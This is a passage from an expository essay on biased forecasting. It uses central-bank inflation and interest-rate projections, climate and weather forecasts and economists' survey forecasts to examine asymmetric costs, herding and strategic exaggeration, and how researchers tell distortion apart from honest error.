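The ratio of the two costs is α ÷ (1 − α). If costs are proportional to errors (p = 1), the simplest estimate of α is the share of forecasts that were too high. If costs rise with the square of the error (p = 2), the estimate is the share of total absolute error that came from forecasts that were too high.

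The choice of p can matter a lot. Suppose six of ten forecasts are too high by one percentage point and four are too low by half a point. With p = 1, α is 0.6, and the forecaster seems to treat a forecast that is too low as 1.5 times as bad as one that is too high by the same amount. With p = 2, α is 6 ÷ 8 = 0.75, and the forecaster seems to treat it as three times as bad.

A more serious problem is that any set of errors yields a value of α, even the errors of a bad forecaster. The method therefore tests whether the share of forecasts that are too high depends on anything the forecaster knew at the time. It should not if the forecaster is only guarding against the worse kind of error. Suppose 90% of a bank's forecasts are too high when interest rates have just fallen, but only 40% when they have just risen. The bank is then neglecting information, and no fixed α can explain the pattern.

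Older tests of rationality assumed that errors in either direction harm the forecaster equally. *Biases in Macroeconomic Forecasts* (Elliott, Komunjer and Timmermann, 2005) showed that even a slight asymmetry can make these tests unreliable, so they can hardly distinguish an irrational forecaster from a rational one who is harmed more by one kind of error.

### Interest-rate projections at five central banks

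A few central banks publish projections of future interest rates, including rates that they set themselves. Frenkel, Jung and Rülke (2021), in *Testing for the rationality of central bank interest rate forecasts*, applied the method to more than 2,200 of these projections. At the longest horizons they studied, all five banks had projected rates that were too high on average:

| Central bank | Period | Horizon | Average excess (percentage points) | Share too high | Implied cost of too low relative to too high |
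|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Czech Republic | 2008–2018 | 18 months | 0.77 | 92% | 12 |
| New Zealand | 1997–2018 | 24 months | 1.02 | 63% | 1.7 |
| Norway | 2005–2018 | 24 months | 1.04 | 78% | 3.6 |
| Sweden | 2007–2018 | 24 months | 1.72 | 93% | 13 |
| United States | 2012–2018 | End of second year | 1.09 | 93% | 13 |

The last column is calculated from the shares, assuming that costs are proportional to errors. The paper's estimates, plotted cost curves and discussion all make projecting too low the costlier error. The abstract reverses this, stating that banks treat projecting too high as twice as costly as projecting too low. The ratio of two is also only one of many, and matches New Zealand's projections at 21 months, exactly two thirds of which were too high.

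The pattern differs at short horizons. Only 24% of Norway's three-month projections were too high, and most estimates of the relative costs of projecting too high and too low are closest to equal at six months. Frenkel, Jung and Rülke (2017), in *Rationalizing the Bias in Central Banks' Interest Rate Projections*, suggest that banks may protect their credibility with accurate short-range projections and use longer ones strategically. For example, when rates are very low, a bank can signal that the weak economy won't last by projecting that rates will soon rise. If people instead came to expect years of low inflation, they might spend less and prolong the slump.

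The data don't establish that motive, though it is plausible. Most of the sample comes from the decade after the 2008 financial crisis, when interest rates stayed lower than many people expected. Sweden's 41 two-year projections were published quarterly and overlap heavily, so they cover far fewer than 41 separate surprises. The American figures come from individual committee members, who all faced the same surprises.

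New Zealand has the longest record, but it does not fit well with the idea that a bank always considers one kind of error worse than the other by a fixed ratio. Its projections tended to be too low when rates were high before the crisis and too high when rates were low afterwards. A bank that always expects rates to return to normal would produce this pattern even if it considered both errors equally bad.

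Frenkel and colleagues also mention that central banks seem to cut rates quickly in a crisis and raise them slowly. A bank that didn't allow for this habit would unintentionally project rates that were too high. Allowing for unequal costs weakened the statistical evidence against rationality in 83 of 136 cases. This is only modest support for the unequal-cost explanation, because the method allows the cost ratio to be set to whatever value fits best.

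### Inflation forecasts at the Federal Reserve

The Federal Reserve's staff forecast inflation before each meeting of the committee that sets US interest rates. Capistrán (2008), in *Bias in Federal Reserve inflation forecasts*, found that these forecasts were systematically too low from the end of 1968 until Paul Volcker became chairman in August 1979, and too high from then until mid-1998. Earlier researchers had considered the forecasts unbiased because the errors nearly cancelled when averaged over both periods.

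After 1979, the Federal Reserve's inflation forecasts were about half a percentage point too high, so a forecast of 3% typically preceded inflation of about 2.5%. According to the working version of the paper, Capistrán Carmona (2005), the Federal Reserve behaved in this period as though forecasting too low were four times as bad as forecasting too high. Before Volcker, it had behaved as though forecasting too low were only a third as bad as forecasting too high. This fits the usual account of Volcker and his successor, Alan Greenspan, as much tougher on inflation than the chairmen before them.

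The paper illustrates how such caution could affect policy with a model in which large errors in the feared direction are especially costly. The best forecast is then

forecast = expected inflation + (φ ÷ 2) × variance of inflation

where φ measures the asymmetry and is positive if the bank fears high inflation more. The bank sets interest rates so that this padded forecast equals its target. Expected inflation therefore ends up below the target, and the gap widens when inflation is harder to predict.

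If errors in one direction did more harm than errors in the other, that could also explain why the staff seemed to waste information. After 1979, averaging their current-quarter forecast with the consensus of professional forecasters would have made it more accurate. Once Capistrán Carmona allowed for this difference in harm, the tests no longer showed that the staff were using information inefficiently.

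Slow learning is the main rival explanation. Staff who were slow to recognise a change would forecast too little inflation while it was rising in the 1970s and too much while it was falling in the 1980s. Capistrán Carmona argues that slow learning does not easily explain how long the biases lasted or why they changed sign. The duration is a fair point, since nearly two decades is a long time to repeat a mistake. The change of sign is much weaker evidence, because inflation changed direction at about the same time.

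Even if the staff did pad their forecasts, they weren't misleading the public at the time, because the Federal Reserve released them only after five years. The forecasters and the policymakers who used the forecasts belonged to the same institution and could share the same costs. (Published inflation forecasts are also subject to a pull toward the target, which is a separate problem.)

### Erring on the side of least drama

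Scientists who advise governments also have reason to fear false alarms. In February 1992, NASA researchers warned that an ozone hole might open over the Arctic. No hole opened that winter, and critics accused the researchers of scaremongering.

Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues (2013) argue in *Climate change prediction* that climate scientists, though often accused of alarmism, are biased toward less alarming predictions. They call this "erring on the side of least drama". Their evidence includes studies finding that the physical-science reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, under-predicted some key features of warming. They acknowledge that over-predictions also occur but find them less frequent.

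The paper also examines two cases, ozone loss over the Arctic and the possible disintegration of the West Antarctic ice sheet. The ice sheet case shows how caution can lower a projection without anyone changing an estimate. In 2007 the IPCC projected that the sea would rise by 18 to 59 centimetres by the end of the century. It excluded any future rapid acceleration in ice flow because it considered the science too immature to support a figure. The IPCC stated this openly, but leaving the effect out of the headline range amounted to treating it as zero, which almost nobody thought was the best estimate.

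Brysse and colleagues suggest that scientific norms such as restraint, scepticism and moderation are the cause. That isn't quite the same as asymmetric loss, because a scientist who demands more evidence for dramatic claims than for dull ones may sincerely believe the milder figure. Any resulting miss would then be an honest error.

Later comparisons only partly support the claim. *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (Hausfather et al., 2020) checked 17 projections of global temperature published between 1970 and 2007. Ten were consistent with the warming that followed, and the number rose to 14 after adjusting for differences between assumed and actual emissions and other influences on the climate. These results show no general tendency to underestimate warming.

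Sea-level projections have a more mixed record. Törnqvist and colleagues (2025) found that the IPCC's mid-range projection from the mid-1990s implied a rise of about 8 centimetres over the next 30 years, close to the observed 9. But the projection underestimated the contribution of melting ice by more than 2 centimetres, and other errors offset most of this shortfall. If scientists do err toward least drama, they seem to do so mainly on poorly understood processes with frightening consequences, such as the collapse of ice sheets.

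Some climate researchers have objected to the broader claim that scientists badly underestimated climate change. Science Feedback's *New York Times op-ed claiming scientists underestimated climate change lacks supporting evidence* quotes Alexis Berg, a climate researcher at Harvard, as saying that projections have been broadly consistent since at least the 1980s. Also, among dozens of climate variables, some will change faster than projected by chance, and listing only those would make any set of forecasts look too conservative.

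Asterisk's *Merchants of Certainty* makes nearly the opposite complaint, that climate science has turned into a campaign against doubt. Both criticisms can be true, because an assessment can choose a central estimate that is too mild and also express too much confidence in it.

### Why rain forecasts lean the other way

Commercial weather forecasters have the opposite problem, because a missed warning hurts them more than a false alarm. Nate Silver reports in *The Signal and the Noise* (2012) that when The Weather Channel gave a 20% chance of rain, it rained only about 5% of the time. People blame the forecaster when they get soaked at a picnic but hardly notice the error when they carry an umbrella on a dry day.

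A simple calculation shows how lopsided the costs would have to be. Suppose the forecaster wants to minimise the squared error of the stated probability, but gives rainy days w times as much weight as dry ones. If the true probability is p, the best number to announce satisfies

announced odds = w × true odds

To report a 5% chance of rain (odds of 1 to 19) as 20% (odds of 1 to 4), a forecaster would have to mind errors on rainy days 4.75 times as much as errors on dry days. With the same weight, the forecaster would report a true 50% chance as 83% and a true 90% chance as 98%, so the exaggeration is proportionally greatest for small chances.

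Climate scientists might understate a danger and weather forecasters overstate it, even though both predict the atmosphere. The difference probably has more to do with who complains about missed warnings than with the subject. A viewer caught in unforecast rain can complain the same afternoon, but someone who loses a house to the sea in 2090 can't complain to the scientists who wrote an assessment in 2007. Intelligence agencies are blamed heavily for missed attacks, but they also have to weigh complaints about false alarms.

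### When a cautious number helps the user

A padded forecast can lead to better decisions, and an institution might defend its caution on those grounds. Suppose a ministry has to choose a year by which to prepare for the technology, and each year of preparing too early costs it twice as much as each year too late. The institute in the running example has the same costs, so the ministry should plan for 2038.

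But the ministry has to know that the institute has already added the three years. If it mistakes 2038 for the best estimate, it will add three more and plan for 2041. Its expected cost is then 8.4 units, which is barely less than the 8.5 from planning for 2035 with no caution and clearly more than the 7.7 from planning for 2038.

Forecast errors affect other users differently. A regulator that loses twice as much from preparing too late as from preparing too early should plan for 2032. If it relies on the institute's 2038 forecast instead, its expected loss rises by about 40%, from 7.7 to 10.8 units. The institute may also want to avoid false alarms mainly because they are embarrassing, which is no reason for a regulator to delay its preparations.

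Capistrán Carmona notes that a forecaster who doesn't know the users' costs, or whose users have different costs, has to give them the full probability distribution. In the running example, the institute could publish a one-third chance of arrival by 2032, an even chance by 2035 and a two-thirds chance by 2038. The regulator would use the first date and the ministry the last. None of these statements, including the one about 2038, is a distortion, because each gives the institute's actual estimate of the probability of arrival by that date.

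Padding a rain forecast is hard to defend for the same reason. Given a probability of rain, people can already decide for themselves based on how much they mind getting wet or carrying an umbrella. Someone who thinks getting wet is ten times as bad as carrying an umbrella should take one whenever the chance of rain is above 10%. If a forecaster pads a 5% chance to 20%, that person will carry an umbrella when, by their own standard, they should have left it at home.

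## How distortion is told apart from honest error

Outsiders rarely see a forecaster's own best estimate, which would reveal any distortion in the published forecast, and a single miss can have several causes. Researchers therefore look for patterns across many forecasts that an honest forecaster would be unlikely to produce, although most of these patterns also have innocent explanations.

### Errors that the forecast predicts

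An honest forecaster's errors should be unpredictable from anything the forecaster knew at the time. Otherwise the forecaster could have used that knowledge to make a better forecast. Forecasters know their own forecasts, so a high forecast should be no more likely to prove too high than a low one. (Researchers also test other predictors, such as the current rate of inflation.)

Suppose the institute in the running example forecasts many technologies, always with a public view and private evidence of the same precision. Whenever the public view is 2040 and its evidence points to 2030, the technology arrives in 2035 on average. The incentives from the reputation and contest models would leave different traces:

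| Institute | Published forecast | Average arrival | Years the outcome moves for each year the forecast moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shades to seem well informed | 2037.5 | 2035 | 2 |
| Honest | 2035 | 2035 | 1 |
| Exaggerates to win a contest | 2033.8 | 2035 | 0.8 |

Marinovic and colleagues applied this idea to forecasts of US economic growth that the magazine *Business Week* collected at the end of each year from 1972 to 2004. They had 1,318 forecasts for 33 years. In their model, the forecasters' weight on private evidence is

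covariance of growth and forecasts ÷ variance of growth = 1.30 ÷ 4.86 ≈ 0.27

To find the honest weight, they needed to know how good the evidence was. The forecasts had a variance of 2.64, much of it unrelated to actual growth, which implies that the noise in the evidence had a variance of about 31.8. Evidence that poor deserves a weight of only

4.86 ÷ (4.86 + 31.8) ≈ 0.13

Each extra percentage point of forecast growth came with only about half a point of extra actual growth. The forecasters therefore exaggerated, giving their evidence about twice the weight it deserved.

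Marinovic and colleagues conclude that competition was the main motive. They estimate reputation's share of the total weight at just 0.5% and can't rule out zero. But that share depends on how the model measures the two payoffs. On the same estimates, a share of about 1.3% would have cancelled the exaggeration completely.

A sincere but overconfident forecaster who thought their evidence was 2.4 times as precise as it was would also give it a weight of 0.27. Overconfidence is a serious rival explanation because Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues (2018) found in *Over-reaction in Macroeconomic Expectations* that professional forecasters typically over-react to news.

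The statistical evidence is also weaker than 1,318 forecasts would suggest, because forecasters' errors are correlated. If sixty forecasters all miss the same recession, their errors reflect a single surprise. Ottaviani and Sørensen report an objection by the economists Keane and Runkle that this correlation makes such tests much less powerful than they appear. The *Business Week* estimate does not correct for it. The model also uses a single public view for all 33 years, although people surely expect less growth when a year begins in recession. An honest forecaster would still pass the test, but this simplification means the weights of 0.27 and 0.13 mix public with private information, so I would not take them literally.

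Studies of stock analysts that controlled for public information and for shared surprises still found strong exaggeration in earnings forecasts, according to Ottaviani and Sørensen. Chen and Jiang, in *Analysts' Weighting of Private and Public Information*, came closer to separating incentives from overconfidence. They found that analysts gave their own information too much weight on average, especially when their forecast was more favourable than the consensus, but sometimes gave it too little weight when their forecast was less favourable. Simple overconfidence should lead analysts to exaggerate good and bad news alike, whereas an analyst whose employer wants business from the company has a reason to exaggerate only the good news.

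The test misses some distortion. If an institute says only "earlier" or "later", and readers translate this into the right average date, the errors are unpredictable even though the institute has withheld part of what it knows. The test also misses an institute that hides all its evidence and repeats the public view.

### Two false signs of herding

Growth forecasts are usually smoother than growth itself. They tend to be too low in booms and too high in slumps, and Ottaviani and Sørensen note that the popular press often takes this for herding. But honest forecasts have to vary less than outcomes, because nobody can foresee everything:

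variance of outcomes = variance of honest forecasts + variance of their errors

In the running example, arrival dates vary around the public view with a standard deviation of 10 years, while honest forecasts vary with a standard deviation of only 7. The worse the evidence, the closer honest forecasts stay to the public view and to each other. On the estimates above, honest *Business Week* forecasts would have had a standard deviation of only 0.8 percentage points. The published forecasts had twice that, 1.6, although they look timid compared with actual growth, which had a standard deviation of 2.2.

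Averages can mislead in a different way. Suppose ten institutes have independent evidence about the same technology, each piece as precise as the public view, and that this evidence points to 2030 on average. Each institute honestly gives the public view half the weight, so their forecasts average 2035. But someone who had all ten pieces of evidence would forecast

(2040 + 10 × 2030) ÷ 11 ≈ 2030.9

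The average is four years too late even though no institute distorted its forecast. Each institute counts the public view once, so it enters the average ten times. A researcher who tested only the average would find predictable errors and might wrongly accuse the institutes of herding. If all the institutes had exaggerated as in the contest model, their average would have been 2033.8, which is closer to the right answer, even though each individual forecast would have been worse.

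### Named and anonymous forecasts

If forecasters distort their numbers to impress an audience, they will presumably stop when their forecasts are anonymous. Comparing named and anonymous forecasts could therefore reveal distortion without measuring the forecasters' private evidence.

Lamont (2002), in *Macroeconomics Forecasts and Microeconomic Forecasters*, found that older, more established forecasters are bolder but less accurate in the *Business Week* survey, where forecasters appear under their own names. According to The University of Chicago Magazine's *The Numbers Game* (1996), the sample covered 118 economists from 1971 to 1992. For each extra ten years of experience, their growth forecasts were another 0.22 percentage points away from the consensus, a large difference for a figure that is often just 2 or 3%.

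Lamont reasoned that age shouldn't matter to forecasters who care only about accuracy. But older people might also be more overconfident, or more attached to an unusual theory. The effect came mainly from 11 people who founded consulting firms bearing their own names, while forecasters who stayed with one employer changed little. This is a better clue to strategic distortion because founders need publicity more than employees do, although people with unconventional views may also be more likely to start a firm.

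Stark (1997), in *Macroeconomic Forecasts and Microeconomic Forecasters in the Survey of Professional Forecasters*, repeated Lamont's exercise with a survey run by the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia. That survey identifies participants only by a code number, so researchers can follow them over time but readers can't credit or blame them. The results contradicted Lamont's, and Stark suggested that a difference in method between the surveys could explain both.

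Some evidence suggests that anonymity does not make forecasters honest. Marinovic and colleagues report that, according to people in the industry, forecasters often send the anonymous survey the same numbers they have prepared for publication, since preparing a second set takes effort and the survey's editor might notice the difference. They also found that the anonymous forecasts were more spread out than the named ones, although under the contest model they should have been less so. Anonymity may also make people careless, since nobody will hold them accountable for a bad forecast.

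Comparing named and anonymous forecasts would give much stronger evidence if researchers could match the two forecasts from the same person for the same quarter. A difference between them would be hard to explain by age, ability or overconfidence. Finding no difference would prove little, because the person may have submitted the same distorted number both times.

### Who gains from attention

Another approach is to compare forecasters who predict the same thing but have different incentives. In *Rational Bias in Macroeconomic Forecasts*, Laster, Bennett and Geoum modelled forecasters whose pay falls with the square of their error. Forecasters who are exactly right also earn a bonus, which they share with anyone else who made the same forecast. In their model, the more an employer values publicity relative to accuracy, the further its forecaster strays from the consensus.

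One study tested for strategic distortion in 1,197 growth forecasts that 129 firms and other organisations made for the newsletter *Blue Chip Economic Indicators* between 1976 and 1995. Forecasts by industrial corporations, which use them mainly for their own planning, differed from the consensus by an average of 0.37 percentage points. The average was 0.82 points for independent forecasters, who have to attract clients. Banks stayed fairly close to the consensus, while securities firms strayed further.

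Departing from the consensus made forecasts less accurate. Over the period, the consensus beat all but one of the 38 forecasters with long records, and its typical error was 22% smaller than theirs. Ten of the 38 beat it in the second half of the period, but none of those ten had beaten it in the first half. Independent forecasters had the largest errors, so better information doesn't seem to explain why they departed from the consensus.

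Consultants working alone may land further from the consensus because they have worse data than a carmaker's economics department, which would make their forecasts noisier. Type of employer explained only 10% of the variation in distance from the consensus. Laster and colleagues' result is still better evidence of strategy than predictable errors alone would be, because overconfidence could explain it only if it varied across employers in the same way.

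Forecasters showed little sign of leaning toward outcomes that would suit their industry. Type of employer explained less than 1% of the variation in whether forecasts were above or below the consensus. This doesn't rule out wishful forecasting, since most of their employers benefit from growth and a comparison between types of employer can't detect a bias they all share.

Laster and colleagues also mention a "Rolodex hypothesis", named after the desktop card file in which journalists kept phone numbers. Some forecasters may benefit from being the person journalists call for a pessimistic quote, whether or not they are right. Such a forecaster should be on the same side of the consensus year after year, whereas the contest model doesn't predict which side anyone will choose.

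### Members with and without a vote

The Federal Reserve's rate-setting committee allows a similar comparison within one institution. The governors and all twelve regional bank presidents submit forecasts, but only the governors and five of the presidents vote at any one time. Most of the presidents' votes rotate on a fixed schedule.

Tillmann (2011), in *Strategic forecasting on the FOMC*, found that non-voters who favoured higher interest rates forecast more inflation than the consensus, while those who favoured lower rates forecast less. Tillmann attributes this to non-voters using their forecasts to influence the discussion. Rülke and Tillmann (2010), in *Do FOMC Members Herd?*, also found that members scattered their inflation forecasts away from the consensus, non-voters more so than voters.

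The link between forecasts and preferred policy can be honest, because anyone who sincerely expects high inflation has a good reason to want higher rates. *Appropriate Monetary Policy and Forecast Disagreement at the FOMC* (Schultefrankenfeld, 2017) found the same link among members who did vote. Those who wanted a higher rate than the majority also forecast higher inflation and lower unemployment. Members may also disagree because of their past experience. *The Making of Hawks and Doves* (Malmendier, Nagel and Yan, 2017) showed that members' lifetime experience of inflation helps to predict their votes, the tone of their speeches and the differences between their inflation projections.

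These honest explanations don't easily account for a difference between the forecasts of voters and non-voters. But non-voters are all regional presidents, while voters include the governors. Eichler and Lähner, in *Regional, individual and political determinants of FOMC members' key macroeconomic forecasts*, found that governors forecast lower inflation and higher unemployment than presidents did, so part of the difference might come from the position forecasters hold rather than whether they vote.

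The results for the presidents alone are more informative. Presidents' national forecasts leaned toward conditions in their own regions, which could be honest if they know those regions best. But the lean was stronger among presidents without a vote and in the year before a president's election to the post, and local knowledge doesn't explain why it would be stronger before an election.

### Confidential and published forecasts

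A confidential forecast can be close to an institution's best estimate. *Central Bank Forecasting* (Binder and Sekkel, 2023) describes several opportunities to compare confidential forecasts with published ones. The Federal Reserve's policy committee publishes a summary of its members' forecasts years before the staff's forecasts are released. Romer and Romer compared the two for 1979 to 2001 and found that the policymakers' forecasts added no useful information to the staff's.

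Binder and Sekkel report possible explanations other than distortion for the committee's forecasts. Nunes found that committee members gave outside forecasts more weight than accuracy would justify. The members may have wanted to represent a range of public views, though shading would produce the same pattern. Ellison and Sargent defended the committee by arguing that its forecasts might describe a worst case, which would help it choose a policy that works even if the staff's model is wrong.

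A published forecast may also differ from a confidential one because the two rest on different information or assumptions. Committee members at the Federal Reserve each assume the interest-rate policy they consider appropriate. At the Bank of Canada, the governing council receives business and consumer surveys after the staff present their projections. The Bank's published inflation forecasts have been more accurate than the staff's confidential ones, though its growth forecasts have not. A published forecast that differs from the confidential one can therefore be the more accurate of the two.

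Confidentiality doesn't remove every incentive to distort a forecast. The Federal Reserve's staff may have padded even their confidential inflation forecasts, and non-voting members of its policy committee seem to have used their individual forecasts to influence colleagues. If an institution distorts its confidential and public forecasts in the same way, comparing them won't reveal the distortion. Outsiders can't make this comparison for the Bank of England, because it doesn't release a separate staff forecast.

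### When the outcome comes only once

Testing whether errors are predictable requires many outcomes, but the institute in the running example forecasts only one technology. If it instead forecast a series of unrelated technologies with the same precision, about 16 would have to arrive before the expected effect of its shading reached two standard errors, a common threshold for statistical significance. A constant three-year delay from fear of false alarms would require about 22 arrivals, and the milder exaggeration in the contest model about 72. Even with these numbers of arrivals, the test would miss each distortion about half the time.

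If an institute updates its forecast every year, readers can look for distortion before the outcome is known by checking whether one revision predicts the next. An honest institute that expects to move its date earlier next year should move it now. If the published date goes from 2040 to 2039, 2038 and 2037, the institute may be releasing bad news slowly to avoid admitting that its first forecast was poor, or it may just be slow to absorb new evidence.

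*Reputation and Forecast Revisions* (Tillmann, 2011) examined Federal Reserve committee members' forecasts from 1992 to 2000. Members who raised their inflation forecast in February tended to lower it again in July, especially if they had no vote, which suggests that they had over-reacted. Compared with actual inflation, the February revisions were too large, while non-voters' July revisions were too small. Tillmann attributes both to reputation, because a bold early revision signals good information and a small late one makes a member look like a more experienced and accurate forecaster. But a theory that can explain both excessive and insufficient revisions is hard to refute, and ordinary over-reaction would explain the February result equally well.

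A forecast arrival date that keeps slipping later is evidence of distortion only if it slips by more than the passing years can explain. Suppose an institute honestly expects a technology in 2035, but by 2031 it hasn't arrived and there is no other news. The institute has to rule out every date before 2031, which moves its average estimate to about 2038.

Long before the technology arrives, readers can also compare institutes that depend on press attention with those that advise clients privately, as Laster and colleagues did. They can check an institute's shorter-range forecasts too, such as those of next year's costs or test results. A good record on these is only partly reassuring, because the institute could still distort its distant forecasts.

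An internal estimate would be the most useful evidence. If an institute's internal memo gives 2035 and its press release from the same week gives 2038, with the same definition of arrival and the same assumptions, the institute would have to explain the three-year gap, whatever year the technology arrives.

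## Central-bank inflation forecasts

Most large central banks have an inflation target, usually 2%, and set interest rates to return inflation to it within about two years. Researchers can soon compare each forecast with actual inflation, so they can test for distortion far more thoroughly than they could with a technology institute's forecasts.

A central bank has a motive to forecast that inflation will return to target, because people act on what they expect. Workers who expect prices to rise by 2% ask for smaller pay rises than workers who expect 4%, and their employers then have less reason to raise prices. If people believe a forecast of 2%, inflation of 2% becomes more likely, and the bank can achieve it with lower interest rates.

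Forecasting a miss would also be awkward, since the bank controls the interest rate. A bank that predicted 3% inflation in two years would be admitting that its policy was wrong, and journalists would ask why it hadn't raised rates. Charles Goodhart joined the Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee when it began in 1997. In *A Snapshot of Central Bank (Two Year) Forecasting*, Goodhart and Pradhan (2023) write that Goodhart soon came to see the committee's basic job as choosing interest rates that would bring inflation back to target by the end of the forecast, generally two years ahead.

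The institute in the running example would be in a similar position if it also ran the programme to develop the technology and the government had set it a 2032 deadline. Publishing its best estimate of 2035 would then mean announcing that the programme was failing.

### The European Central Bank, 1999 to 2023

In *The Bias of the ECB Inflation Projections*, Granziera, Jalasjoki and Paloviita (2024) tested whether the European Central Bank's inflation forecasts were biased toward its inflation target. They used the bank's quarterly projections from 1999 to 2023, which run from the current quarter to eight quarters ahead. To limit the influence of crises on the results, they removed the largest errors, such as those above 1.5 percentage points in forecasts three to five quarters ahead.

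The researchers found no significant bias on average in the ECB's inflation forecasts at any single horizon, though the forecasts pooled across horizons were too low by a small but significant 0.1 percentage points. Because errors in opposite directions can cancel, they also divided the forecasts by the inflation rate when the ECB made them. The dividing line, estimated from the data, was about 1.8% for every horizon except the current quarter. Other researchers had already estimated that the ECB was in practice aiming for about that rate. Until 2021 its official aim was the rather vague "below, but close to, 2%".

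When inflation started above 1.8%, the ECB's forecasts were too low by 0.10 points one quarter ahead and by 0.37 points four quarters ahead. The ECB expected high inflation to fall back to target sooner than it did. An error of 0.37 points is fairly large for a sample that leaves out the crises. When inflation started below 1.8%, the forecasts were too high by less than 0.1 points, which was not statistically significant.

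The result is fragile. For forecasts four quarters ahead, the average error differed by 0.46 points between high and low starting inflation, a difference significant only at the 10% level. Moving the line between high and low from 1.8% to 1.85% shrinks the difference to 0.17 points, which is no longer significant. Much of the result therefore depends on forecasts the ECB made when inflation was between 1.80% and 1.85%. Granziera and colleagues take this sensitivity as a reason to estimate the line instead of assuming one.

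Some earlier researchers grouped forecasts by how high inflation turned out to be. Grouped this way, the ECB's forecasts four quarters ahead were too low by 0.75 percentage points when inflation was high, twice as much as before. But this larger figure is poor evidence of distortion, because even honest forecasts are usually too low when the outcome is high.

### Outside assumptions and standard models

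The ECB's forecasts depend on assumptions about interest rates, the exchange rate and the price of oil, which it takes mostly from financial markets. If those assumptions were wrong, the inflation forecasts could be wrong too. Granziera and colleagues used the ECB's confidential records to test these assumptions one at a time.

Mistaken oil-price assumptions explained more of the difference in forecast errors between high and low starting inflation than errors in interest rates or exchange rates did. Adjusting for oil prices roughly halved the difference one quarter ahead, and it was no longer statistically significant. Four quarters ahead, the difference was as large as before the adjustment.

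They then asked whether standard forecasting models would have made the same mistakes with the data available at the time. The table uses their estimates to show how far inflation exceeded each forecast, on average, when inflation started above the dividing line. A negative number means the forecast was too high.

| Quarters ahead | ECB | No change from latest inflation | Prediction from past inflation alone | Model of output, inflation and interest rates | Always 1.8% |
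|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | −0.03 | −0.05 | 0.14 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 0.21 | −0.07 | −0.06 | 0.17 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0.29 | −0.15 | −0.10 | 0.41 | 0.29 |
| 4 | 0.37 | −0.13 | −0.19 | 0.39 | 0.21 |

The two simplest models erred in the opposite direction from the ECB, because they predicted that high inflation would last longer than it did. A constant forecast of 1.8% every quarter would have produced errors more like the ECB's. Granziera and colleagues conclude that standard models can't explain the bias.

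The model of output, inflation and interest rates doesn't fit that conclusion. The paper describes the model's errors as over-prediction, but by the paper's own definition of an error they are under-prediction, and four quarters ahead they are about as large as the ECB's. Central banks widely use models of this type. The model's errors don't match the ECB's exactly, since it also tended to forecast too little inflation three and four quarters ahead when inflation started low. The estimates are also imprecise. Still, forecasters who sincerely trusted a model like this could have made much the same mistakes as the ECB when inflation was high.

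Granziera and colleagues suggest that the ECB may have been trying to steer expectations, though they don't claim to know the cause. They cite a model by Gomez-Barrero and Parra-Polania in which a central bank has the strongest incentive to do so at intermediate horizons, where it still knows something the public doesn't and can still influence the outcome. Capistrán explained the Federal Reserve's forecasts by arguing that it treated some errors as worse than others. That explanation fits the ECB less well, because a bank that mainly feared high inflation would forecast too much of it.

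### Evidence from other inflation targeters

Charemza and Ladley (2016), in *Central banks' forecasts and their bias*, found signs that, in countries with an inflation target, the forecasts staff prepare for rate-setting committees are biased toward that target. They found no clear evidence of this bias in other inflation forecasts.

They also modelled a committee that votes on interest rates using an altered forecast. When expected inflation is already close to the target, altering the forecast, even with good intentions, makes the committee less likely to hit the target and makes deviations last longer. This is presumably because members who see a forecast of 2% see little need to act. A forecast meant to reassure the public can therefore mislead policymakers as well. The problem is smaller if members learn from experience how far to trust the forecast.

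The Bank of Korea offers a cleaner test than the ECB because it announces its target as a number. The midpoint of its target was 3% for most of the period until 2015, and the target has been 2% since 2016. Seong and Lee (2025), in *Are the Bank of Korea's Inflation Forecasts Biased Toward the Target?*, compared the bank's half-yearly forecasts since 1999 with outcomes. In their comparison, the average inflation forecast showed no significant bias at any horizon, as with the ECB.

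Inflation forecasts one and three quarters ahead were biased toward the target, too low in periods of high inflation and too high in periods of low inflation. The joint test showed no significant bias for the current period or for two or four quarters ahead. Unemployment forecasts showed little sign of bias on average. Growth forecasts were too high by 0.5 percentage points three quarters ahead and 0.3 points four quarters ahead, which looks more like ordinary optimism than a pull toward an inflation target.

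Oddly, the bias is significant in forecasts for one quarter and three quarters ahead, but not in those for two quarters ahead. The Bank's forecasts for one and three quarters ahead come from its first report in each half-year, and the others come from its second. It published no first reports from 1999 to 2001, so the two sets don't cover the same years, which may explain the pattern. The samples are also small. Only 25 forecasts were for three quarters ahead, and the Bank made ten of those when inflation was above target.

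Seong and Lee also classify each forecast by actual inflation in the quarter when the Bank published it, though the Bank hadn't yet seen the whole quarter. A late jump in prices could both put a forecast in the high-inflation group and make it too low. This could create some apparent bias even if the Bank was honest, especially in one-quarter-ahead forecasts, whose forecast period includes that quarter.

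### A bank that believes in its own policy

A central bank can sincerely forecast that inflation will return to target. Suppose inflation is 3% and the target is 2%. The bank's economists believe that inflation will be 2.6% in two years if the interest rate stays at 4%, and 2% if the rate rises to 5%. The bank raises the rate to 5% and forecasts 2%. The forecast is conditional on this policy, which the bank chose because it expected inflation to reach 2% as a result.

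Goodhart and Pradhan (2025) argue in the published version of their paper that a central bank has to believe its policy will achieve its target, so its two-year forecast should usually be close to the target. If a bank with a 2% target could fully offset each shock within two years, it would honestly forecast 2% every time, and inflation would still vary around 2% because of later shocks. A long series of two-year forecasts at the target is therefore not evidence of distortion. Some banks base their forecasts on the interest rates that markets expect, but the reasoning still mostly holds if markets expect the bank to do what is needed to meet its target.

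The forecasts that Goodhart and Pradhan collected are close to the target. After adjusting for a change in the target, the Bank of England's two-year forecasts averaged 2.01% from 1997 until the 2008 financial crisis and 2.00% from 2011 to 2019. The ECB's forecasts averaged 1.74% before the crisis, while inflation averaged slightly over 2%. From 2011 to 2019 they averaged 1.56%, while inflation averaged just under 1%. The ECB thus expected inflation to come down to its aim for most of the first period and to rise toward it for most of the second, but inflation usually did not move as expected.

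Goodhart and Pradhan think that central banks sincerely overestimated their own influence. They argue that in normal times forecasters assumed too readily that households and firms look ahead and trust the inflation target. Forecasters also missed the trends that were holding inflation down in the 2010s, such as weak demand or a growing labour supply.

Goodhart and Pradhan dismiss the idea that central banks knowingly published biased forecasts. They point out that hundreds of experts in many countries worked on these forecasts over several decades. In a democracy with a free press, they argue, someone would have leaked the deception and destroyed the bank's reputation. Goodhart adds, from his experience inside the Bank of England, that the process involved no conscious deception.

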